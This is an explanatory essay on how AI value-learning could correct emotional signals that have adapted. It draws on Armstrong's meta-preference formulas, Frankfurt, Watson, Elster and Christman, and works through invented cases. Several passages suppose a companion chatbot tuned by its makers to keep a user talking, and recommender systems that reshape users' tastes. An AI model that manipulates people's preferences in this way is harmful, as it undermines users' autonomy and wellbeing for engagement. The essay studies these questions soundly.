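# Using meta-preferences and endorsement tests to correct emotional signals that have adapted

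## Why a feeling can stop tracking what a person values

People often treat feelings as evidence of what someone values. A man who sells his boat and regrets it for years evidently cared about it, and if he never thinks about it again, his friends will assume he didn't. Such feelings, and the words and facial expressions that convey them, are *emotional signals*, and researchers who want machines to learn human values have proposed using them in a similar way. But feelings also adapt to circumstances. Someone who has lost a thing they valued may in time stop missing it, and to an observer it then looks as if they never valued it. The usual remedies use both the feeling and a judgment about it, made by the person or by someone else.

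### What behaviour leaves open

A person's actions, like their feelings, can be a misleading guide to what they value, because people make mistakes. Under what economists call *revealed preference*, someone who chooses tea over coffee is taken to prefer tea. But a student who fails an exam usually did not want to fail. To infer the student's values from their behavior, an observer has to know which parts of the behavior were errors, and identifying them requires some prior idea of what the student wanted.

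Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this circle into a theorem. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* is a table of how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner* is whatever turns those values into conduct, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the conduct. Suppose the observer sees all of it, and can predict what the person would do in every possible situation. Then for any reward function one cares to name, there is still some planner that would produce exactly that conduct. (The proof takes a line: pick the planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the conduct regardless.)

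The same act can even fit opposite values. In one of their examples, Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, calls a bet from Bob. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the one pair of cards that would beat hers. Watching Alice on other evenings would help show which she wants in practice, but only because people already make many assumptions about each other.

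Scientists usually choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data, but that doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits a person's behavior can be reversed, so that the person has the opposite values but is bad at pursuing them in a way that produces the same behavior. They prove that the reversed pair needs a program only slightly longer, in any reasonable programming language. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest of all, such as that the person values nothing and just happens to behave that way. A believable account has to specify the strength of every bias and even explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with qualitative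 arguments, that believable accounts need longer programs than absurd ones, but the reversal result alone shows that simplicity can't identify what a person values.

### Regret as an added assumption

People still often agree when they judge each other's motives. They must therefore share some *normative assumptions* about which of a person's reactions count as evidence of what that person values. No amount of behaviour could establish these assumptions. In the post *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a candidate assumption, which was to treat feelings and expressions of regret as true information about the reward function.

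In Armstrong's example, a person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and would say "happy" on getting the sword and "unhappy" on getting the iPhone. These remarks don't yet show that the person prefers swords, though most listeners would conclude that they do. The gift is chosen at random, so the person's only action is the remark, which Armstrong treats simply as an act that may be rewarding for its own sake. If the person is rational, the behaviour shows that they like saying "happy" at least as much as "unhappy" when holding a sword, and the reverse when holding an iPhone. They could have those preferences about what to say and still want the iPhone more.

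If we also assume that the stated regret is accurate, we can rule out every reward function that favours the iPhone. This settles what the person wants, but not how competent they are. That leaves the odd possibility that they want the sword, want to lie about wanting it, and are so bad at lying that they blurt out the truth.

To deal with the bungling liar, Armstrong lets the person act beforehand to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. Someone who says they wanted the sword looks rational if they had worked to get it, and anti-rational if they had avoided it. A person could still be competent at getting swords and incompetent at talking about them, but that requires a more complicated planner. If many variants of the experiment show the same pattern, a preference for simple explanations starts to favour the ordinary reading. That preference was useless on its own, but it helps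 somewhat once regret has determined part of the reward.

Armstrong judged the assumption "kinda" good. Regret about a gift means one thing in private and another in front of the relative who gave it. Once the assumption needs a long list of exceptions, simplicity again stops being a useful guide. He also warned that regret must be combined with other assumptions, since a system that relied on regret alone would minimise regret. A commenter on the post imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which someone regrets every choice they make, so their regret provides no information about what they wanted. Adaptation can produce the opposite condition, in which a person no longer feels regret about anything, including the losses that mattered.

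### Adapted feelings and adapted preferences

*Hedonic adaptation* is the weakening of an emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances, good or bad. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, describe a model that researchers have often used for it. Each person has an adaptation level, the amount of some good that feels neutral to them, and how they feel depends on the gap between what they have and that level. The level itself keeps moving toward what they had recently:

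$$AL_t = aX_{t-1} + (1-a)AL_{t-1}$$

Here $X$ is what the person has, $AL$ is the adaptation level, and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. Suppose someone who sells encyclopedias is used to selling three a day and adapts at a speed of one half. On Tuesday they sell five and feel +2. On Wednesday they sell twelve, and on Thursday four. On Friday they sell five again, but feel −1. If sales then stay at five, the disappointment halves each day.

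The feeling would also have approached zero at a steady fifty a day, or at a steady one. This makes it hard to infer values from feelings. In the model, once circumstances have stayed the same for long enough, the feeling carries information about recent changes and almost none about whether the circumstances are good. Real people don't always adapt this fully. Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant to the model for experiences that stay pleasant however familiar they become (their example is pizza). Adaptation to major life events is also often incomplete. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* reports that divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability are associated with lasting changes in well-being.

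The way people report a feeling can change even when the feeling doesn't. If a quadriplegic person and a non-disabled person both rate their happiness at 80 out of 100, they may be equally happy. But Frederick and Loewenstein point out that the quadriplegic person may be comparing themselves with other quadriplegic people, comparing the present with the despair of the first weeks of quadriplegia, or using a lower standard for an 80.

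An *adaptive preference* is a preference that has shifted to fit the options a person has. The standard example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in the chapter *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), named the phenomenon and asked what follows for a society that counts only people's preferences. The fox's opinion can hardly justify excluding him from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour because he expects to go without them. Yet if only his preferences count, the exclusion would seem to do him no harm. Strictly, the fox in the fable has made a factual mistake, because the grapes are fine. According to the *Preface* (2016) to the reissued book, a fox with a true adaptive preference would simply have stopped wanting them.

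Hedonic adaptation concerns how a person feels, and adaptive preference concerns how a person ranks the options. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a prisoner whose feelings adapt while his ranking stays the same. At first he is miserable in a seven-foot cell, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. Later the misery lifts, and he wants the nine-foot cell more strongly than before. He would presumably still walk out if someone opened the door, so anyone who mistook his calm for approval of prison could discover the error by offering him the choice. Offering grapes to the fox who has stopped wanting them might reveal nothing, because he would turn them down.

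Feelings and interests tend to change together. When Frederick and Loewenstein explain how someone might adapt to paraplegia, they mention taking up Scrabble in place of tennis, which is a change of interests as much as of feelings. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that "hedonic adaptation" covers a range of processes, some closer to dulled sensation and others to lowered aspirations or new priorities. People also disagree about whether any of these changes makes a preference suspect. Polly Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, holds that none of the main accounts of adaptive preference gives grounds for calling adapted patients irrational, and that health policy should not discount what they prefer. The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with a different sort of case. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability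 approach and adaptive preferences*, cites his remark that people who are hungry, ill and without shelter can score high on happiness if they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies".

### Mira and Tomas

Two invented people illustrate the problem. Mira became paraplegic five years ago. She is content and has no regrets about her life as it now is. Tomas has talked every day for two years with a companion chatbot, a program that simulates a friend, and has meanwhile let his friendships lapse. He doesn't feel lonely or regretful.

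Both give the same signal, no regret. Read in Armstrong's way, it counts equally in favour of each life. Yet many people would take Mira at her word and have doubts about Tomas. (Not everybody would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) cites writers who suspect that disabled people with a high opinion of their own lives resemble the fox, and others who reject the comparison.)

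Part of the difference may lie in the purpose adaptation serves. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that feelings such as hunger and pain direct attention to needs, and that when an unpleasant state persists, that is some evidence that it can't be changed. Fading distress then keeps a person from wasting effort. This explanation fits Mira, whose injury is permanent, but fits Tomas poorly, since he could phone an old friend tonight. If loneliness works like hunger, the chatbot may have dulled the feeling that would have led him to call.

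People may also be reacting to the cause of the contentment. Nobody arranged Mira's, while the company that runs the chatbot may well profit from Tomas's. These are reasons to look harder at Tomas's case, but they don't establish that he is wrong about his own values. He may never have liked his friends much. His lack of regret doesn't show whether he has lost something or found something he likes better.

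### What people want to want

Further evidence may come from what Tomas thinks of his own tastes. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences or feelings; philosophers also call it a second-order preference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of a guilty pleasure, a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the paper's authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, having noticed how much good food contains them.

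Ashton and Franklin were writing about recommender systems, the software that chooses what a person watches or reads next. Such software can change users' tastes while learning them, and some users are glad of the change. In their view, finding out whether a user welcomes a new taste requires learning the user's meta-preferences, because knowing what caused the taste does not settle the question. People also have preferences about which processes may alter their preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) stress the importance of these *preference-change preferences* and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. Tomas might be happy to prefer the chatbot's company and still object on learning that its makers had tuned it to keep him talking.

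There are three main proposals for correcting an emotional signal that has adapted. The first is to give weight to what the person wants to want, and Armstrong has worked out formulas for the weighting. The second is an *endorsement test*, which accepts a change in desire or feeling only if the person approves of the change or of how it came about. The third is to ask how the change looks to an *unadapted judge*, a person (or a hypothetical version of the same person) whose feelings have not adjusted to the circumstances.

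Armstrong's post on regret briefly described an early version of this approach under the heading "Meta versus feeling". He suggested studying how regret works by asking people meta-questions, such as whether the regret they or others expressed in different situations was likely to be genuine. If we assume their answers are correct, which is itself a normative assumption, they give us a more complex understanding of regret and narrow down the possible planner-reward pairs. As an alternative, he mentioned looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

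In the follow-up, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), he considered training a machine on a database of human statements with the misleading ones labeled, but observed that the labels are also human statements and could mislead too. He still recommended asking questions, since everything a machine learns from people is a human answer of some sort, but he wanted to identify the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves first, and to interpret the answers in that light. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If asked whether their lack of regret is genuine, Mira and Tomas will probably both say yes, and they will be sincere.

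## Giving weight to what people want to want

A person can be content without being glad of it. Tomas might sincerely say that he doesn't miss his friends but wishes he did. On one view, this wish is a better guide to what he values than his calm is, and an observer should use it to correct what the calm suggests. The idea of wanting to want something goes back to a debate about free will, in which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used it to explain how people can be at odds with their own desires.

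### The unwilling addict

In 1971 Frankfurt described two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt called him an unwilling addict. The other may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt called such a person a *wanton*.

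Wanting the drug is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of the craving is a second-order one. Frankfurt gave a special name, *second-order volition*, to the wish that a particular desire should be the one that leads to action. A doctor who treats addicts might like to feel the craving, in order to understand it, and have no intention of ever taking the drug. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no second-order volition in favour of it. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions was what made someone a person. (The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* object that this is a bit stipulative, since an adult without any would presumably still be a person.)

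When the unwilling addict forms his volition, he makes the wish to abstain more truly his own and comes to see the craving as something that acts on him from outside. This is why he can say that he takes the drug against his will. The two addicts behave the same way, but someone who knows about the volition has a reason not to treat the unwilling addict's craving as evidence of what he values.

Frankfurt's discussion also includes a willing addict, who is just as addicted but glad to be. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's summary, this man acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but he lacks free will because the desire he acts on is only by coincidence one he wants to have.

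Tomas could be any of these people. If he is pleased to have outgrown his friends, he is like the willing addict, and if he has never thought about it, he is a wanton in this respect. If he wishes he missed them, he is closest to the unwilling addict, except that his desire is too weak rather than too strong. This difference matters because Frankfurt held that a person can want a desire to move them to action only if they already have that desire. So Tomas can have a second-order volition in favour of friendship only if some wish for friends has survived his two years with the chatbot.

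Frankfurt was writing about freedom, and he allowed that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought. Anyone who uses them to correct a feeling must also assume that what people want to want is better evidence of their values than what they feel. This is another normative assumption, and Armstrong has tried several ways of building it into a machine.

### Something is a bias if the person thinks so

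The earliest of these attempts is Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, from around 2016. It starts with a person's revealed preferences and corrects them with a bias term. The person's own higher-order preferences entirely determine that term, so nothing counts as a bias unless the person regards it as one at some level. Armstrong mentions people who are prejudiced but don't want to be, and addicts who now want to stay addicted but would never have wanted it if they hadn't started. He also includes standards that people want to meet in their decisions but often don't, such as being consistent from one day to the next.

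A person's own judgement may be the only guide to which of their leanings are biases, though it may seem odd to rely on the biased person for this. *What are biases, anyway*, a later post on the same problem, says that prejudice has exactly the same form as a preference. It makes a person favour some things over others, as a liking for jazz does, and people call it a bias because they don't endorse it and would prefer to be rid of it. (Weakness of will is different, because it changes the relative weights of preferences that the person already has.) Tomas's contentment also has the form of a preference, and a machine that mistakes it for one of his values may then strengthen it. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns that AI systems trained on human behaviour may mistake human irrationalities in general for values and then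 optimise for them.

Meta-preferences can also be wrong for the occasion. Armstrong retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waitress comes back to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would rather not decide like this, so they have a meta-preference that their choices shouldn't depend on options they turn down. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake violates it, because the same slice would have been the greedy choice if the largest one hadn't been on the plate. The guest needs a third-order preference that favors good manners over the meta-preference. Armstrong allows one more order above that and then stops, because he suspects an endless series might not converge on an answer.

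When preferences of different orders conflict, Armstrong gives precedence to the higher one, a rule he adopted because he had no better one. He saw that a wish to stop procrastinating is good only if it doesn't reduce imagination too much. Judging that requires some sort of weighing, but he wasn't sure how it would work. As a stopgap, he let a third-order preference for imagination overrule part of the second-order preference against procrastination.

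Under this rule, even a faint wish by Tomas that he missed his friends overrides his adapted contentment, however deep it is. If he has no such wish, his contentment is left uncorrected. The result therefore depends heavily on finding out whether the wish exists, and Armstrong was uneasy about how the machine would do this. He suggested that it study the person's behaviour over the previous year, which it can no longer influence. But many meta-preferences never show in behaviour, so the machine might have to work out what the person would have endorsed if asked, and it could then steer the answer by its choice of questions.

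### Weights and endorsements

Armstrong found a way to do the weighing in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). He takes every statement of value that a person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" or "I want to keep slim", and gives it two kinds of number. The *weight* $w(v)$ measures how strongly the person holds the value $v$, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100. The *endorsement* $\theta(v,R)$ measures how far the value approves or disapproves of some reward $R$, from −1 to 1. A reward here is just something a machine could pursue on the person's behalf, such as bacon or slimness. The machine should then pursue the sum

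$$\Theta=\sum_{R}\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{v}w(v)\,\theta(v,R)\Big)R$$

In words, take each possible reward and add up the weights of all the values that approve of it, subtracting the weights of those that disapprove. If the total is negative, replace it with zero. (Later in the post Armstrong replaces the present weights with the ones he expects the person to arrive at in futures where their values develop "naturally".)

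The zero is there because rejecting a desire is different from desiring the opposite. Suppose someone's wish to be slim has a weight of 30, and their resolve not to worry about how heavy they are has a weight of 50. Simple subtraction would give slimness a value of −20, and a machine using that value would try to make them fat, when they only wanted to stop caring. A value of zero respects that. A person who did want to be fat would endorse the opposite reward, which is a separate term in the sum.

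The same distinction applies to adapted feelings. When Tomas says he doesn't want to be someone who is content without friends, he isn't asking to be lonely. A machine that turned his disapproval into a goal of its own might take away the chatbot and leave him alone and miserable. Under Armstrong's formula, his disapproval can at most cancel the contentment, and any positive case for friendship has to come from values that favour it.

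Values can endorse or disown other values too, and that is how meta-preferences enter the scheme. Someone who thinks that all human enhancements are fine thereby disowns their own reluctance to have liposuction. The trouble begins when values refer to each other in a circle. Armstrong's remedy is to put all the values in some order and go through them one at a time, adjusting each only by the values that came before it:

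$$W(v)=\max\Big(0,\ w(v)+\sum_{u\text{ before }v}W(u)\,\theta(u,v)\Big)$$

He then repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. For example, a person might have a wish to be easygoing, with weight 3, and a wish to be ambitious, with weight 2, each completely opposed to the other. If the easygoing wish comes first, it stays at 3 and reduces ambition to 0. If ambition comes first, it stays at 2 and reduces the easygoing wish to 1. The averages are 2 and 1, so both wishes remain but are weaker. Armstrong saw "no real insight here", so he told readers who weren't interested in the mathematics that they could skip this part.

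The method had trouble with one kind of self-reference, which arises because many people don't like to be told what they want. If a machine told such a person how much, all things considered, they valued bacon and slimness, they might reject the answer on principle, whatever it was. Armstrong wasn't sure how to resolve this, or whether he needed to. Someone who objects equally to every answer can perhaps be overruled without loss, and if they object to some answers more than others, the machine can try to minimise their objection.

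### The robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

In 2019 Armstrong gathered these ideas into a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function, which scores every way the world might go. The agenda starts from the small comparisons that people make in their heads, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor", each with a strength. A machine would collect these by asking brief hypothetical questions, then use the meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, an outside commentary, describes the procedure as sorting preferences by level and aggregating them from the top down. That avoids the averaging over every order, but how to handle meta-preferences that refer to each other in a circle remains unsolved.

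Higher preferences no longer override lower ones automatically. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

*Full toy model for preference learning*, from the same year, applies the procedure to a robot in a room with a conveyor belt. The robot has to put bleggs (blue eggs) into one bin and rubes (red cubes) into another. Armstrong imagines that somebody trained it sloppily, so its preferences are slightly inconsistent. It prefers a rube in the rube bin to a rube in the blegg bin with a strength of 20. It also prefers the rube bin to the floor with a strength of 12, and the floor to the blegg bin with a strength of 12. Since 12 and 12 make 24, not 20, no set of scores can satisfy all three. The compromise is to give a rube 10.46 points for being in the right bin and −10.46 for being in the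 wrong one, with the floor at zero. (This is the $x$ that minimises $20(2x-20)^2+24(x-12)^2$, which weights each preference by its strength.) The robot's preferences about bleggs are weaker, at 17, 9 and 9, and the same calculation gives 8.60.

The robot also has some weak preferences about the belt. It would rather have a rube on the floor than on the belt (strength 2), and it dislikes seeing any object move one step towards the exit (strength 1). Armstrong's method turns these into a strange set of scores, ranging from +2 to −4.44. A blegg gets a positive score at some positions on the belt, because none of the robot's preferences compare a blegg on the belt with a blegg off it, and the method fills that gap by setting the average scores for the two cases equal.

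The robot has two meta-preferences. The first, of strength 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It removes the belt scores completely, even though some were larger than 2, because a meta-preference changes the weights of the preferences below it, and the belt preferences had weights of only 2 and 1. The second, of strength 1, is that the robot should treat bleggs and rubes alike. It moves each weight one step towards equality, so the rube weights fall to 19, 11 and 11 and the blegg weights rise to 18, 10 and 10. A rube now scores about 9.84 points and a blegg 9.22, which shrinks the gap between them by two thirds. Armstrong notes that closing it would take a strength of 1.5.

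So a mild meta-preference can cancel a mild preference but will barely weaken a strong one. This is a problem for adapted feelings, because the better a person has adapted, the stronger their contentment is likely to be, and the stronger the meta-preference needed to correct it.

The robot may also have views about the procedure itself. The strength of its answers to some questions varies from one time to the next, and it might prefer to discount the preferences on which its answers vary most. That discount would give 9 points for a rube and 8.40 for a blegg. Armstrong combines this result with the undiscounted one, weighting the first by how strongly the robot wants the discount and the second by a *default weight* for the standard procedure, which the designer has to choose.

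These calculations are for an imaginary robot. Armstrong looked for a real machine-learning agent to use instead but couldn't find a suitable one, and he assumed that a learning algorithm could group the robot's answers correctly. Numbers such as 20 and 1 come from survey-style answers, and a commenter on the post pointed out that people answer surveys badly in ways they don't notice. For instance, they find it hard to use one scale consistently for things that differ in importance by several orders of magnitude.

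### Tomas in numbers

Suppose a machine could nonetheless measure the strength of Tomas's preferences. His contentment with having few friends has a weight of 5, and his remaining wish for friends has a weight of 1. But Tomas also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 3, against losing interest in his friends. Subtracting 3 from the contentment and adding 3 to the wish gives 2 and 4, so the wish for friends now outweighs the contentment. The machine would therefore remind him to ring someone rather than book him another evening with the chatbot.

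Suppose that after two more years, Tomas's contentment and his wish for friends haven't changed, but his meta-preference has faded to strength 1. The weights become 4 and 2, so contentment outweighs the wish for friends. Neither his friends nor his day-to-day feelings about them have changed. The correction has failed because he minds less about not missing them. The tipping point is a strength of 2, where both weights are 3.

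These sums use the rule from the 2019 agenda. Armstrong's earlier rules give different results with the same numbers. If higher-order preferences always take precedence, friendship wins both times, since any meta-preference is enough. If the machine averages over every ordering of the preferences, as in the 2018 scheme, the meta-preference has an effect only in the half of the orderings where it comes before the contentment, so on average it shifts each weight by half its strength.

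| Rule | Meta-preference of strength 3 | Meta-preference of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher orders take precedence (*Learning (meta-)preferences*) | Friendship wins | Friendship wins |
| Meta-preferences adjust the weights first (2019 agenda) | Friendship wins, 4 to 2 | Contentment wins, 4 to 2 |
| Average over all orders (*Resolving human values, completely and adequately*) | Contentment wins, 3.5 to 2.5 | Contentment wins, 4.5 to 1.5 |

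The first rule protects Tomas best if his meta-preference fades, but it also gives a passing whim enormous influence. Under the averaging rule, he would need a meta-preference stronger than 4 before anyone reminded him to ring a friend. Armstrong offered averaging as an adequate way to resolve circular references and did not claim that half strength was right, but the choice of rule decides the outcome in a case as finely balanced as this one.

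### Why should a desire about a desire count for more?

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised an objection to Frankfurt that applies to all three rules. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving, a wish to abstain, and a further desire that the wish to abstain should win. But the further desire is itself only a desire, and to add it to the conflict, Watson wrote, is "just to increase the number of contenders". The addict could be a wanton about his second-order desires, caring no more about them than the wanton cares about his craving. A third-order desire in favour of the second-order one would be open to the same doubt, and so would any desire above that.

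Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 paper and answered that a person can end it by making a decisive commitment to one of their first-order desires. He said the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson thought this amounted to refusing to go any higher, which he called "arbitrary". And if a commitment is what ends the regress, the orders of desire are unnecessary, because a person can commit directly to a course of action.

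In 1987 Frankfurt tried again, in an essay on identification and wholeheartedness. He compared siding with one of your desires to checking a sum. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that someone who has checked a sum several times may decide that no further checking is warranted. They could always check again, and they may not have proved that no mistake remains, but it would be odd to call their decision to stop arbitrary. A person who has sided with one of their desires in this way, and has no remaining conflict about it, is wholehearted. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that this stops the regress but argues that it still doesn't give Frankfurt the account of personhood he wanted.

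The comparison with checking a sum probably does show that stopping can be reasonable. It is less clear that it shows why the desire a person stops at has authority over the others. A sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone has finished checking it, so a further check might catch a mistake. If a further check on a desire could catch only a remaining conflict, then anyone without inner conflict passes, however the conflict ended. By that test Mira is wholehearted, and Tomas would be too if he had no doubts about the chatbot.

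Watson had a different account of what makes some wants special, based on the distinction between desiring something and *valuing* it, which involves judging it to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the aims and principles they would say make up a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. People usually ask first which action is most worth taking, and only then want the corresponding desire to prevail. If this is right, the question for Tomas is primarily whether friendship is worth having, and only secondarily whether he likes being the sort of man who doesn't miss it.

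Watson also gave a reason to care when a feeling fades. People value eating partly because they get hungry. But he thought they would be uneasy about a life in which something always took away their hunger and tasteless capsules fed them, because they judge that the appetite itself is worth having. Someone living that way would never feel deprived. The chatbot case is very similar if Tomas thinks that wanting company is part of a good life and something has removed that want. He can make that judgment without feeling lonely at all.

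This account has its own problems. Watson observed that a strong desire can temporarily influence a person's judgment of what is good, and he later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace a course of action they don't think is best. But the account does explain why a meta-preference might deserve some weight. If Tomas wishes he missed his friends because he thinks friendship is good, the wish is a sign of what he values, but it may be a sign of very little if he wishes it because a magazine article made him feel inadequate. Armstrong's numbers measure only the strength of a meta-preference, so the machine can't distinguish these cases unless it also examines Tomas's reasons.

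Armstrong's work suggests a different response to Watson, which is to stop looking for the source of the authority. He thinks people's preferences are contradictory and incomplete, so someone has to construct a usable whole from them instead of finding a true utility function already in their heads. This is why he prefers to speak of "synthesising" preferences rather than learning them. In the 2018 post, he requires only that the result be *adequate*. It shouldn't lead to anything disastrous by the person's current standards, and any strong value or meta-value should strongly influence it unless the person's other values firmly oppose it. These conditions don't require second-order desires to have special authority. In the 2019 version, Armstrong more or less grants Watson's point by treating a meta-preference as one more contender, with a strength like any other and a particular role.

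This avoids the regress but leaves the designer with many free choices. Armstrong hoped these choices wouldn't matter much, as long as every reasonable version avoided disaster. That hope is plausible for disasters, because most people have strong preferences against being killed or left in total isolation, and almost any way of adding up preferences would preserve these. It helps less with Tomas's choice between an evening with the chatbot and an evening with a friend. Neither is a disaster, and the result depended on whether a designer averaged over orders.

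A designer again has to use judgment when the meta-preferences themselves are bad. In a discussion of Armstrong's 2019 post *A theory of human values*, a commenter objected that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". The reply was that in those cases one should give more weight to the preferences. That seems right for a father who wishes he were less soft on his children, if the softness is the best thing about him. But somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. If they defer to the father's own higher-order wishes, they face Watson's question of what gives those wishes authority.

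## Asking whether people endorse how they were changed

Suppose Tomas has a double with the same desires at every level. The double also prefers the chatbot to his friends and is glad of it, but a hypnotist he never agreed to see made him that way in one afternoon. Armstrong's formulas would give identical results for both men, because their only inputs are the men's current desires. Many people would trust the double's contentment less, because they think it matters how a desire came about. Several philosophers have tried to say which ways of acquiring a desire are acceptable, and most leave at least part of that decision to the person concerned.

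### Behind the fox's back

The quotations at the head of Elster's *Sour grapes* include the prayer of Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for the serenity to accept what one can't change, and S.-C. Kolm's remark that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes. So Elster objected to people fitting their wants to their circumstances only when the change happens "behind the back" of the person. He contrasted this with *character planning*, in which people see that their options are limited and deliberately shape their wants to suit. For example, a pianist who injures her hand and sets out to learn to love teaching is planning her character.

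Elster noticed that the two kinds of change also tend to have different results. The fox belittles what he can't have, and people like him often give up more than their circumstances require. A planner usually comes to value what is available more, and can stop once wants and possibilities match. Mira sounds like the fox if she now says that tennis was always a silly game, and like a planner if she says that tennis was wonderful and Scrabble has turned out to be good too.

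These are only symptoms, and Elster never quite said what the underlying difference was. Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, found three candidates in Elster's text and rejected them all. Elster calls the fox's change "purely causal", but deliberate planning presumably also has causes. He calls the change unconscious, but people also get hungry unconsciously, and nobody thinks that makes hunger suspect. Finally, Elster suggests that mere drives shape the fox's wants, whereas meta-preferences shape the planner's.

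That last idea would suit anyone who agrees with Frankfurt, but Colburn objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife brought up to be obedient hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't hate it. If the hatred fades because of that wish, a meta-preference has shaped her desire, so she counts as a planner. But the wish itself may be her way of adapting to a society that offers independent women very little.

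Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, proposed looking at the person's preferences after the change. He argued that they are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. Suppose Tomas still admires loyalty and thinks his sister is lucky to have close friends, but no longer cares about having any himself. His preferences are now inconsistent, and an observer could discover this without any record of the last two years. The inconsistency seems a useful warning sign, though a thorough enough adaptation would presumably change his opinion of loyalty as well.

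Elster's distinction between deliberate and unchosen change counts somewhat against both Mira and Tomas. Tomas never decided to stop missing anyone. Mira may have taken up Scrabble on purpose, but much of her misery probably lifted by itself, as misery often does. But Elster was writing about preferences rather than moods, and it would be harsh to fault Mira for grief that faded without her choosing it.

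### Would they have resisted?

Freedom from inner conflict, which satisfied Frankfurt, was not enough for John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*. Brainwashers could produce a perfectly harmonious set of desires, and their victim might go on developing along the same lines for a lifetime. Christman therefore looked at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions in full. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

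- they paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention;
- the lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- the reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

"Minimally rational" is a weak requirement that excludes glaring contradictions among a person's beliefs and circular preferences. Christman at first applied the test only to desires. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he called that focus too narrow and hoped the model would also cover values, character traits and other psychological states, which would seem to include contentment.

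Mira does well here. She would have resisted the injury with everything she had, but the test concerns her contentment, and what matters is how she stopped being miserable. If someone had pointed out in the second year that she was thinking less about walking, she would probably have been relieved. So she can hate what happened to her and still endorse the way she adjusted to it. (Not everyone would. A widower might fight the fading of his grief because it feels disloyal.)

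Tomas is harder to judge because he wasn't paying attention. Whether he would have resisted if he had been depends on what he would have noticed. He might have shrugged on realising that he had turned down four invitations in a month, but been furious to learn that the company had adjusted the chatbot's replies to make their conversations longer. Both are part of the process, so Christman's test has no definite result for Tomas until somebody decides how much of the process he has to know about.

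Not resisting a change is also weaker than approving of it. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires wins, would resist nothing and so seems to pass easily. Christman's later version of the test, which Quante (2012) examines in *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, still requires only that people not be alienated from their attitudes. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman also took seriously the worry that such tests assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

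### Influences that work only while hidden

Colburn starts his own answer by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself requires *endorsement*, meaning that the person would judge the thing valuable if they reflected on it, and *independence*, meaning that nothing would undermine that reflection. Neither condition requires actual reflection, so a talented pianist who goes into cancer research without ever weighing up the two careers can still have decided for herself.

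Independence fails when an influence is *covert*, which for Colburn means that it is hidden from the person and would stop explaining their commitment if they knew about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and at the interval people want ice cream and think they want it on its merits. If the manager confesses, some of them may still want it, but the explanation has to change. Either they have found their own reasons for wanting it, or they are left with a craving they disown. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

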